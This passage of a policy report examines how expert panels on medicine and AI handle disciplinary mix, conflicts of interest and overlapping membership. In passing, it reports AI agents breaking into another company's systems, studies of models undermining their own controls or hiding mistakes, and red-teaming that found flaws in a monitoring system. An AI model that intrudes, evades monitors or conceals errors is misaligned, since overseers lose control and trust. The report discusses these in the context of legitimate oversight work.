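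A panel can also look more mixed than it is. Fitch and colleagues describe a US panel on two treatments for blocked heart arteries, bypass surgery, which surgeons perform, and angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens the artery with a balloon. The panel had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform invasive procedures, one cardiologist who doesn't and two general physicians. The surgeons and invasive cardiologists compete for patients, so they could check each other's claims about which procedure works better. But they held six of the nine seats, and both groups may favour a procedure when drugs would be enough.

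The choice of specialties can also follow local custom. In the Netherlands, a panel on treatments for an enlarged prostate included only urologists, because general practitioners there don't choose between the more and less invasive treatments. That is a sensible reason to want urologists, but general practitioners could still have questioned how often an invasive treatment is worthwhile.

Mixing disciplines doesn't reliably bring a panel closer to the research either. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) analysed an experiment in which 346 participants in 20 groups rated mental health treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. The organisers gave only some of the groups a literature review.

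A separate analysis of 16 groups rating these treatments compared groups of only general practitioners with groups that also included specialists. The groups' judgements agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely in groups without specialists, in groups that received the literature review, and where the evidence matched what clinicians already believed.

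These results cover only one set of treatments, and clinicians sometimes have good reasons to depart from a trial, such as having patients unlike those in it. Still, adding specialists didn't help, although giving everyone a good literature review did. Hutchings and Raine prefer mixed groups because they can consider a wider range of opinions, which is a more modest claim than saying they are more accurate.

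### Status, the chair and anonymous rounds

A seat on a panel doesn't guarantee influence. In *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development*, Pagliari (2002) observed one panel for several months while it wrote a guideline for primary care, and used transcripts to classify what members said. Although the group was friendly and kept to its task, members' professional role and status markedly affected how much they contributed. Attendance also varied considerably between meetings, so the mix of people present wasn't always the one the organisers had chosen.

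The RAND/UCLA method gives some protection against this because a nurse who says little still rates every scenario, and her rating counts as much as a professor's. A consensus panel lacks this safeguard, so the chair may take her silence for agreement. But even under the RAND/UCLA method, the professor can persuade her before she rates, and private ratings don't make up for arguments that nobody raised in the discussion.

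The chair's job is therefore partly to get quieter members to speak. In the RAND/UCLA method, the moderator also has to find out why ratings differ. Two doctors may disagree about an operation, or they may have different ideas of what "high surgical risk" means, in which case reading out the definition may be enough. The moderator doesn't push for consensus, because the method is meant to detect agreement, not create it. Fitch and colleagues believe good leadership can largely control the biases of a face-to-face meeting. They also suggest being careful about inviting domineering people or anyone with rigid views on the subject.

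Organisers who follow this advice and check informally whether a candidate will "work well" with others may end up with a panel whose members think alike, because the person colleagues describe as rigid may be the only one who disagrees with them.

Another option is to keep the members apart, as in the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve forecasts, including forecasts of how technology would affect warfare. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. They then see how their answers compare with everyone else's and can revise them. This repeats until the answers are stable, the group reaches consensus or the planned number of rounds is complete. The RAND/UCLA method is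 a modified Delphi, with a meeting between the two rounds of ratings.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate and lets a junior member disagree without embarrassment, but it also removes information that members might want. If someone argues anonymously that outside audits of AI models are impractical, the other members can't tell whether that person is an independent auditor or works for a company that would have to pay for an audit.

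The organisers of a Delphi study pick the experts and usually write the questions. If they invite 40 engineers and five lawyers, the engineers' view will dominate the results. The lawyers may also move towards the majority after seeing the group's answers, without having learned anything new, so convergence between rounds is weak evidence that the group is right.

### What counts as a discipline in AI?

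Medicine has recognised specialties, so an organiser can count the surgeons on a panel. The boundaries between fields are less clear in AI, and even a list of the relevant fields can favour one kind of expert.

The EU consulted the public on the rules for its Scientific Panel in 2024. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger safeguards against extreme risks from AI, proposed naming five categories of expertise the panel needed. Four were how models work and learn, model evaluation, safety engineering and cybersecurity. The fifth combined particular industries, fundamental rights, equality, ethics, the social sciences and other fields. The institute wanted "proportionate representation" across all these, with particular attention to technical depth.

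If each of the five categories had received an equal share of the panel's 60 seats, 48 would have gone to technical experts and 12 to others. It makes sense to have many technical experts on this panel, since it assesses the most capable models and a specialist in employment law can't tell whether a safety test was well designed. But an engineer is no better placed than the lawyer to decide what level of discrimination in hiring is acceptable. How many seats each field should get depends on which of these questions the panel will spend its time on.

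Experts also differ in a way that job titles don't show and that may matter more. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell broadly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that could escape control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek things like resources or their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

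People may become more worried as they learn more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, just as doctors who believe in surgery are more likely to become surgeons. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, and 111 people are a small sample of the field.

If the organiser of a panel on catastrophic risk requires published work on AI safety, most members will probably be worried already. Without that requirement, the organiser may get people who have never considered the main arguments. Two computer scientists can disagree more about these risks than a computer scientist and a lawyer, so mixing disciplines won't produce a balance of views. The organiser could ask candidates how likely they think various harms are, and appoint people with a range of answers.

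Larger surveys don't yet show how much field of expertise matters. For example, the combined results that Saeri and colleagues published don't show whether security specialists and social scientists rank different risks highest.

### Whose priorities shaped the UN panel's first report?

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues made a complaint of this kind about the first report of the UN's scientific panel. They objected that it concentrated on the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and covered the inequalities and widespread harms caused by existing AI systems much more thinly. They wrote that these emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They said they didn't doubt those members' integrity, but wanted to know how the panel had chosen and ranked its topics.

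A match between a report's priorities and the panel members' research is weak evidence of bias. The General Assembly appointed people with outstanding expertise, and some of them became prominent by studying catastrophic risk. The finished report would look the same whether they persuaded their colleagues with good arguments or their colleagues deferred to them.

The critics' priorities also match their research. Dignum is a professor of responsible AI, and several of the others study AI's effects on people and institutions. A panel of people like them would probably have written more about existing harms, and a researcher who works on loss of control could then have made the opposite complaint.

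Later events have given the panel's emphasis some support. Its September brief covered AI agents that had broken into another company's systems that summer, so loss of control was no longer only a forecast. But one serious incident doesn't establish how much of a report should cover such incidents rather than, say, unfair decisions about welfare payments.

The stronger part of the complaint is that readers can't see what the members disagreed about or who was on each side. The report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point", but forty people from many disciplines and regions must have disagreed about something important. Herrin and colleagues found the same problem with the aneurysm panel, where the summary ratings hid a consistent difference between the surgeons and everybody else. They could discover this only because RAND had kept each member's ratings.

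Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish how it selects priorities, set out the competing views where members disagree, and explain how it handles minority positions. As a simple start, each of the 40 members could privately rate the importance of every proposed topic before and after the discussion, and the panel could publish the spread of ratings for each field of expertise. If the social scientists rated existing harms much higher than the computer scientists did, readers would know that the final ranking depended partly on how many of each were on the panel.

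A different mix of disciplines would not fix another weakness that Tucker and colleagues identified. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence, including benchmark scores, from developers and people close to them. A misleading score will mislead both an economist and an engineer unless one of them knows how the developer produced it.

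### How DECIDE-AI recruited its experts

Some panels in medical AI defined their mix of disciplines before they started. One of them produced DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI systems that help doctors make decisions. It lists what researchers should report, such as how the system works and how people used it, but doesn't set a level of acceptable risk.

For a two-round Delphi study, the organisers named 20 categories of people with a stake in the subject and recruited experts from them. The first round had 123 participants and the second had 138. Naming the categories beforehand makes it harder to fill a panel with like-minded colleagues, because an empty category is easy to notice. But it doesn't give each category equal weight. When everyone's rating counts the same, a category with 20 people has ten times the influence of one with two.

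The group also shrank to 16 people for the meeting that settled the guideline's final content and wording. At least four of the 20 categories therefore had no member at the meeting, unless some attendees belonged to more than one.

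## Can panels exclude conflicted experts and keep the expertise they need?

A panel can refuse to appoint anyone with a conflict of interest, instead of relying on disclosure or a balanced membership. Whether it can do this and still have the expertise it needs depends on how many well-qualified people have no relevant ties, and on who decides which ties count.

### Eliminate conflicts or manage them?

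When the European Commission was setting up its Scientific Panel on AI, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued for excluding all experts with conflicts of interest. Its September 2024 letter quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

ICCL also cited a March 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a pharmaceuticals case, and warned that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. For example, a company facing a penalty might object that a panel member had consulted for its competitor. On this argument, a strict rule protects the regulator as well as the public.

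That November, ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked the Commission to exclude any candidate who declared a conflict of interest. It also objected to a passage in the draft rules that told officials to consider possible conflicts when assigning tasks, since a panel without conflicts would have none to consider. It said the Commission could put experts with conflicts on the separate Advisory Forum if it ran short of experts. ICCL thought a shortage unlikely because the Commission and national governments already fund the best academics, but academics with public grants can also take company money.

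Zenner (2025) took the opposite position in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act, argued that the best AI researchers often have some contact with industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test a model for weaknesses. In Zenner's view, this need not be a problem if the panel includes "a decent number" of experts without ties and is impartial as a group. Zenner doesn't say how many would be enough, and ties that all favor the same interests wouldn't cancel out.

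Zenner worried more about the panel's nationality quotas, which could also keep out some of the best people. Governments insisted on those quotas, so they were willing to give up some expertise for another goal. They can't easily reject a conflict rule just because it also loses some expertise, although the two restrictions together leave fewer candidates than either does alone.

As a compromise, the final rules exclude people who work for AI providers but leave officials to handle many other ties task by task. Medicine has tried both approaches, and some of the results are measurable.

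### Looking for 17 replacements

*Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) describes a "shared pool" dilemma, in which government committees and industry want the same scientists. The FDA commissioned a consultancy to find out whether its advisory committees could avoid this problem.

Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, first compared 124 standing members who had taken part in 16 meetings, 32 of whom had needed waivers for financial conflicts. The researchers scored each member on years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications and h-index. (An h-index of 20 means that 20 of a person's publications have each been cited at least 20 times.) They rescaled each measure from 0 for the lowest member to 1 for the highest, then averaged each member's four results.

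Members with waivers had an average expertise score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for those without. The 0.09 gap is equivalent to about 260 more publications or 14 more years of experience, all else being equal. Among members with waivers, however, the size of the financial interest had no clear relationship with expertise.

This comparison probably exaggerates the link between expertise and industry ties. The study covered only people who attended, and the FDA often grants a waiver because it needs a person's expertise. A less prominent member with the same shares might have had to miss the meeting. The score also measures general prominence, so it can't show who knew most about the drug under discussion.

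In the second half of the study, Ackerley and colleagues tried to find replacements for the 17 members who had received waivers at the four meetings with the most waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, most of whom scored at least 0.40. An FDA employee then searched the candidates' publications for declarations of interests. Thirty had declared that they had no conflicts, 32 had direct financial ties to drug companies and five had indirect ones. The employee found no information on whether the other three had conflicts.

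| Field | Members with waivers | Candidates who had declared no conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical neurology | 5 | 10 |
| Cancer and blood disease | 3 | 6 |
| Biostatistics | 2 | 5 |
| Pharmacology | 2 | 1 |
| Cancer nursing | 1 | 3 |
| Health literacy | 1 | 2 |
| Clinical pharmacology | 1 | 1 |
| Endocrinology | 1 | 1 |
| Lung disease and asthma | 1 | 1 |

Every field except pharmacology had enough candidates. But three fields had only one candidate for a single seat, so one refusal would have left that seat empty.

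Some of the 30 probably had conflicts that the search missed. The FDA ran the same search on the 17 current members, all of whom had conflicts, and found ties for only 13. Three of the others had declared in print that they had no conflicts. If the search missed candidates' ties at the same rate, about 48 of the 70 had conflicts, including eight or nine of the 30. That would leave about 21 people for 17 seats, though this estimate is very rough because the rate is based on only 17 people.

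Ackerley and colleagues concluded that it was "speculative" whether a conflict-free panel could be created, and that trying to create one would cost more and could delay decisions. Several public interest groups, including Consumers Union and the Union of Concerned Scientists (Drug Store News, 2007), reanalysed the study and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts (FDAnews, *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say*, 2007).

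The data don't settle the argument, because nobody asked the 70 candidates whether they had conflicts or would serve. The FDA also had an interest in the answer, since it commissioned the study of its own practice and did part of the analysis.

### Waivers and empty seats after 2007

Congress tightened the rules in the same year. According to the FDA, the new law allowed a waiver only if a committee needed it to get essential expertise, and capped how many the agency could issue each year.

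Waivers became much less common. GAO cites two studies of the FDA's drug committees that linked the decline since late 2008 to the law. In Ackerley and colleagues' sample, 26% of standing members had waivers. From 2015 to 2024, the FDA's annual waivers never exceeded 4% of the number of meeting participants. These figures count different groups of people, but the gap is large.

Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but they remained rare, so the FDA can evidently hold meetings without many of them. However, it also admits some people through authorisations for relationships that only look like a conflict. It granted 123 of these between 2018 and 2024 and, unlike with waivers, doesn't publish the details.

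The FDA also had trouble filling seats. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reported vacancy rates as high as 24% in fiscal 2012. RPM Report's *Conflict Over Conflicts* described recruitment as a persistent challenge, especially since the rules had been tightened five years earlier.

Without a comparable vacancy rate from before 2007, it isn't possible to say how many of those seats were empty because of the law. The FDA's recruiting methods may have contributed. In 2008, GAO found that officials considered word of mouth the most effective method, but it produced a limited number of nominations, and wider outreach might have made recruitment easier. Members who are asked to suggest names also tend to suggest people they work with, who may have ties to the same companies.

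Vacancies and waivers are easy to count but a poor measure of the quality of a committee's advice. A committee with two empty seats may still give good advice, or it may lack the one person who understands a drug's side effects.

### The chest physicians' experiment

For the ninth edition (2012) of its guideline on preventing and treating blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians tried to keep conflicted experts' knowledge while limiting their influence. Neumann (2014) describes the policy in *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a doctoral thesis that includes two studies of it.

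The college rejected 13 of 150 nominees because their financial conflicts were excessive. It put a methodologist (a specialist in research methods) in charge of each of the 14 chapters that made recommendations. These methodologists had no declared conflicts, and each had a clinical expert as deputy. Experts with conflicts could help prepare and interpret the evidence, but they were supposed to stay out of the discussion that decided a recommendation and not vote on it.

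The policy treated intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones. An expert had an intellectual conflict if, for instance, she had written a study that bore directly on the recommendation. In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues (2014) examined the declarations for 431 recommendations. For 63 of these (15%), at least one panel member had an intellectual conflict serious enough to bar them from voting but no financial conflict that serious. A policy that covered only financial conflicts would have let those members vote.

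Of the 15 methodologists and leading clinical experts interviewed, 12 said their chapter panels had applied the limits on discussion loosely. One methodologist admitted to being "a little bit lenient" and letting everybody comment. The ban on voting made little difference to most of the guideline, because only nine of its 628 recommendations went to a formal vote at the final conference.

Most members with conflicts ignored the ban on voting too. In *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy*, Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013) surveyed all 67 people who attended the conference, where voting was electronic and anonymous. They then searched the voters' publications for ties not declared to the college. They could assess eight of the nine votes. In seven of these, members with conflicts abstained only about eight times out of 102.

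The exception was a vote about specialised clinics, in which all 14 members with known conflicts stood aside. During the discussion, one person had called out to a speaker, "You are conflicted", which may have reminded the others. The vote didn't concern a particular drug or device, so a search for company ties was unlikely to reveal members who had kept quiet about a conflict, and the true share who stood aside may have been lower.

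The other seven votes may not have been deliberate rule-breaking. Members had declared their interests only for the chapter they worked on, but at the conference they voted on other chapters too. The search of publications found most of the conflicts, and some of those ties may have ended.

Neumann and colleagues tested whether the extra votes mattered by assuming that every member with a conflict had voted with the majority. On that assumption, two results could have changed. One was a ten-vote preference for warfarin and similar drugs over a type of heparin, an injected drug. Of the fifteen members with conflicts who took part, nine had ties only to makers of the heparin and one had a tie only to a maker of warfarin. If these ties influenced anyone, they probably narrowed the majority.

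Strong recommendations, which are meant to suit nearly all patients, fell from 64% of the total in the guideline's previous edition to 33% in the new one. Some interviewees partly credited the conflict policy. But the college had also begun applying GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence and the strength of recommendations, more strictly. Guyatt, Eikelboom and colleagues (2013), in *A guide to GRADE guidelines for the readers of JTH*, attribute the increase in weak recommendations to closer adherence to GRADE, with conflict rules as only one of several changes behind it.

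No second panel considered the same evidence under the old rules, so the studies cannot separate these explanations. They also did not test whether the new recommendations were more accurate or better for patients. Guyatt and Akl helped design and then evaluate the policy, and the interview study discloses their investment in GRADE. However, they did publish the voting results, which reflected poorly on the policy.

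The policy may have deprived the panels of some expertise. A few methodologists feared that the guideline was less rich because some experts had lost interest or been excluded. In two of the 14 chapters, the methodologist and the clinical expert clashed, and those involved didn't want to work on the next edition. Still, six of the ten leading clinical experts came to view the policy favourably. All ten valued having a methodologist without conflicts, although some complained that the policy overlooked the methodologists' own stake in GRADE.

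An expert restricted by one panel can still influence doctors through another guideline. According to *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, an article critical of the widespread use of drugs to prevent clots, the college limited the role of the first author of its guideline's previous edition because of financial and intellectual conflicts. Three months after the ninth edition appeared, the same person was first author of a Canadian guide to preventing clots, which was partly funded by Pfizer.

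### Who replaced the US vaccine committee?

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. In June 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members, saying that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee.

Declared conflicts had become rare. Kanter and colleagues reported in the journal *JAMA* that August that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. On a committee of 17, 5% is less than one person. Some members might have had ties they didn't declare, but officials could have checked each member against the public database of company payments to doctors instead of dismissing everyone, including the members who had no conflicts.

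Kennedy named eight replacements within days. One withdrew during the review of members' financial holdings. Two others had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a vaccine maker. A rule covering only payments from manufacturers would miss this kind of tie, which could also affect someone's judgement of a vaccine.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued over the changes to the committee and to the vaccine schedule. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily suspended both Kennedy's appointments and the schedule changes, as reported in Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). According to Techdirt, which is fiercely critical of Kennedy, the court did so because he hadn't followed the law on how federal agencies make decisions.

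The government appealed. At a hearing, judges questioned parts of the order, and one said he couldn't tell what authority it was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. In California, another federal judge has let a group of states pursue a separate challenge to the reduced recommendations for children, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

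These cases are largely about procedure, so they may never resolve whether the former members' interests justified removing them. But they show a danger in excluding every expert who has a conflict, because whoever decides what counts as a conflict can then remake the panel. A government that disliked an AI panel's warnings could remove many of its members by citing a research grant or an old consulting contract.

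An exclusion rule is harder to misuse if it defines disqualifying ties in advance, officials apply it to one member at a time and publish their reasons, and someone other than the person who appoints replacements makes the decision. Managing conflicts without removing members can also be abused, since an official could repeatedly keep the same critic out of discussions, but the critic would still be on the panel.

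### Chairs, witnesses and caps

Of the options between full exclusion and full participation, requiring only the chair to have no conflicts would probably lose the panel the least expertise, because it restricts one seat. The chest physicians' experience supports this option, though the evidence is mostly participants' opinions. The chair also needs a method for assessing evidence. More than 70 organisations had adopted one such method, GRADE, by 2013. AI safety has nothing as well established, so the chair of an AI panel would have to rely more on personal judgement.

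A panel can also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who make the recommendation. The chest physicians let conflicted experts help with the evidence and tried to keep them out of the decision. A WHO guideline on avian influenza was stricter. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* reports that methodologists without conflicts prepared the evidence summaries and chaired the panel. This gives better protection, because choosing the comparisons and interpreting the trials can largely determine a recommendation before anyone discusses it. An AI panel could ask independent statisticians to summarise a developer's safety tests, then let them question the engineers who ran the tests.

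Some medical panels have since moved closer to full exclusion. *Views Towards a Novel Conflict of Interest Management Approach* (Honein-Abouhaidar, El Rayes and colleagues, 2020) explains that Canada's 2017 opioid guideline aimed for a voting panel with no financial or intellectual conflicts. The chest physicians' college now has the same aim for its guideline panels, but writes in its policy only that it "strives" to achieve this (CHEST, 2023).

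Experts with conflicts can still give evidence as witnesses. The FDA can let guest speakers with a conflict present research to its committees without a formal waiver, as long as they acknowledge the conflict at the meeting. GAO counted 22 guest speakers at 17 recent meetings on opioids, and 15 of them made a statement about their financial interests. A witness who answers questions and leaves has less influence than a non-voting member who stays for the whole discussion.

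If a panel excludes conflicted experts but hears them as witnesses, its remaining members must know enough to question them. This could be difficult in AI, because a developer's engineers may be the only people who know how they trained a model. A panel that relies on such witnesses also needs the power to demand documents, because otherwise the company can decide what the panel learns.

A cap admits a limited number of conflicted experts as full members. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), the Oxford proposal that the UN didn't adopt, combined a cap with exclusion. It barred anyone with current direct ties to industry or government, or significant indirect ones, from the main committee. Below that committee, four working groups of 15 to 20 people could each include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. Those three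 would make up 15% to 20% of a group, while some medical rulebooks allow conflicted experts to make up nearly half.

The number three isn't based on research into how many conflicted members it takes to sway a panel. It also offers less protection than it seems to, because the working groups would decide by consensus, so one determined member could hold up a report. Morse and colleagues partly address this by asking reports to include all credible positions, so that a dissenter could add a view without having to block everyone else's.

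Organisers also have to keep to any cap they set, which many of the medical organisations that Campsall and colleagues studied failed to do. The definition of a tie matters too. The Oxford proposal aims to keep the main committee free of industry ties by excluding current employees and well-paid consultants, but it would admit former employees and doesn't mention shares. An engineer could therefore resign from an AI developer, keep her stock and join the committee.

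## Do small, overlapping pools of AI experts undermine independence?

The FDA had trouble finding advisers without industry ties, even though medicine has many specialists. Far fewer people can judge whether a safety test on one of the most capable AI models was sound, and some of them advise several bodies at once. If two panels agree because they share members, or because their members work together, readers may wrongly treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

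### Who sits on more than one panel?

The UN panel has 40 members, the EU's Scientific Panel has 60, and 13 chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the EU's code of practice. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 60 writers and advisers by name, not counting the governments' nominees. A fifth, unofficial group of seven reviewers graded AI companies' safety practices from A to F for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

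These groups have 180 places, and 165 people fill them. Thirteen people belong to more than one group.

| Groups | People who belong to all of them |
|---|---|
| UN panel, EU panel, Code leaders and Safety Report | Yoshua Bengio |
| EU panel and Code leaders | Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald |
| EU panel and Safety Report | Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz, Charlotte Stix |
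| UN panel and Safety Report | Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf |
| Code leaders and Safety Report | Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Privitera, Marietje Schaake |
| Safety Report and Index reviewers | Stuart Russell |

The UN and EU panels have 99 members between them and share only Bengio. He is also the only UN panel member among the Code's leaders. He co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the Safety Report and chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation. He is an ordinary member of the EU panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs. Nobody else belongs to more than two groups, so the overlap is mostly in leadership roles.

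The Code's leaders are the exception to the low numbers. Four of the 13 sit on the EU panel, and three others wrote for or advised the Safety Report. The links were closest in the working group Bengio chaired. IEU Monitoring (2024), which reposted the European Commission's biographies, describes Privitera, one of his vice-chairs, as the Safety Report's lead writer, so both men were leading both projects at once. The other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had been a researcher at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and had co-founded the British institute that supplies most of the Safety Report's secretariat. All three may have been excellent choices, but every leader that a participant in the group could turn to with a disagreement about the Safety Report's view of a risk had a link to the report or to Bengio.

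Smaller roles add more connections. Six other members of the EU panel, including its chair, informally reviewed the Safety Report, so ten of the panel's 60 members had some part in it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page lists the governments' nominees as of July 2025. They include Balaraman Ravindran of the UN panel, Nuria Oliver, who co-chaired a Code group, and Yi Zeng, an Index reviewer. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. These connections are weak, since an informal reviewer may have read a single chapter and the nominees gave only technical feedback.

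The UN and EU panels share only one of their 99 members, which makes the pool of experts look larger than it is. The panels' rules left little room for overlap, however small the pool. Nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway must fill at least 48 of the EU panel's 60 seats, and only ten of the UN panel's members come from those countries. At least three of those ten work for companies that provide AI, which disqualifies them from the EU panel.

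### Shared employers and funders

People who never serve on the same panel can still work in the same building, read each other's drafts and depend on the same budget.

| Organisation | People on the panels |
|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi (EU panel) |
| Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin (EU panel); Bernhard Schölkopf, who helped found it (UN panel) |
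| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix (EU panel) |
| Mila | Yoshua Bengio, its founder; David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj (Index); Shalaleh Rismani and Sören Mindermann (Safety Report) |
| Stanford University | Rishi Bommasani, Anka Reuel and Marietje Schaake (Code); Nestor Maslej (Safety Report); Silvio Savarese (UN panel) |

The University of Cambridge says two former members of its Leverhulme Centre, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, are also on the EU panel. The centre therefore has past or present links to five of the 60 members. The EU's nationality limits don't prevent this overlap, because the three current colleagues count as Irish, Spanish and Italian. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation would have excluded one of the three. In *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also announces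 three members, who are nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China.

Five of the Index's seven reviewers have some link to the official bodies, although the Index shares almost no members with them. Two reviewers belong to Mila, Russell advised the Safety Report, and Zeng was China's nominee to it. Robert Trager directs the Oxford initiative where Marta Ziosi worked when she became a vice-chair of the Code. These biographies and lists show no such link for Sharon Li or Sneha Revanur.

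Employer counts can exaggerate how closely panel members are connected, though. Stanford is large enough that two of its researchers may never have met. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists ten of its affiliates on the EU panel. Three are at the Max Planck Institute, but the others all work for different universities and institutes. Belonging to the same network is much weaker evidence of shared interests than having the same employer.

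Funders are harder to trace because membership lists leave them out. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) helps by requiring applicants to declare support that they or "the research entity to which you belong" received in the past five years from any organisation with an interest in the panel's field. This includes non-profit organisations as well as companies, so it should cover foundations that give grants for AI safety. If one foundation supported the employers of eight members, a reader could find this by comparing the 60 published declarations, provided all members had completed theirs fully.

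The UN panel and the Safety Report don't publish such declarations, so nobody can do the same for them. This makes the panel ICCL criticised the easiest place to test its claim that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators.

Even a complete list of funders would not show whether funding shaped experts' views. A foundation concerned about catastrophic risks will choose researchers who already share that concern, just as drug companies hire doctors who already like their drugs. Its grants can still affect who has a job in the field, and therefore who is available when a panel advertises for members, without changing anyone's mind.

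### Evaluators who need the companies' permission

Some EU panel members work for organisations that test AI companies' models. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, and Stix was working there when the 2026 Safety Report came out. Hjalmar Wijk works for METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do without human help. Both organisations need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

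In late 2026, evaluators' access became more formal. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

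Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its arrangement for a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from a test that the company restricted.

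Critics thought OpenAI had offered too little. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge, but praised the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Because the arrangement is voluntary, it also creates a conflict of interest for any participant who sits on a public panel. OpenAI can choose whether to extend the four-month pilot, which gives it some power over the people running it.

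Evaluators have conflicting incentives. An evaluator that wants a company to renew its access has a reason to be tactful about that company. But it also gains if regulators require more outside testing, which would give it a reason to favour strict rules. Many evaluators also work with the company's competitors. Apollo Research, for example, published assessments of an OpenAI model in September 2026 and a Google DeepMind model in October. Having several clients may protect an expert's judgement somewhat, since in the largest study of FDA votes, committee members with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors did not clearly favour the maker.

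There is also evidence that evaluators with access still publish unfavorable findings. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had published similar findings about Anthropic in March. These reports are reassuring, though readers can't see whatever METR agreed to leave out.

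Confidentiality may be a bigger problem for the panel than favouritism. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names Wijk as one of two leaders of a study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them, made in close collaboration with four large developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. If an evaluator on the EU panel learns under such an agreement that a model hides its mistakes, they may be unable to mention it when the panel discusses that model, even if they know more about the danger than any other member.

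### Does the EU's ban cover an employer's contract?

The European Commission's Regulation requires an expert to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" if this could affect their independence. Read literally, this applies to the expert's own contracts, so Apollo Research's and METR's agreements with OpenAI would not disqualify the people who work for them. However, an evaluator who works on site might have to sign an access or confidentiality agreement personally, which would come much closer to a prohibited contractual relationship.

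The Regulation can arguably be read more broadly, because its purpose is to keep experts independent of AI providers. A chief executive whose organisation depends on OpenAI's cooperation is hardly more independent than a consultant with a small contract. The US law on FDA advisers uses this broader approach.

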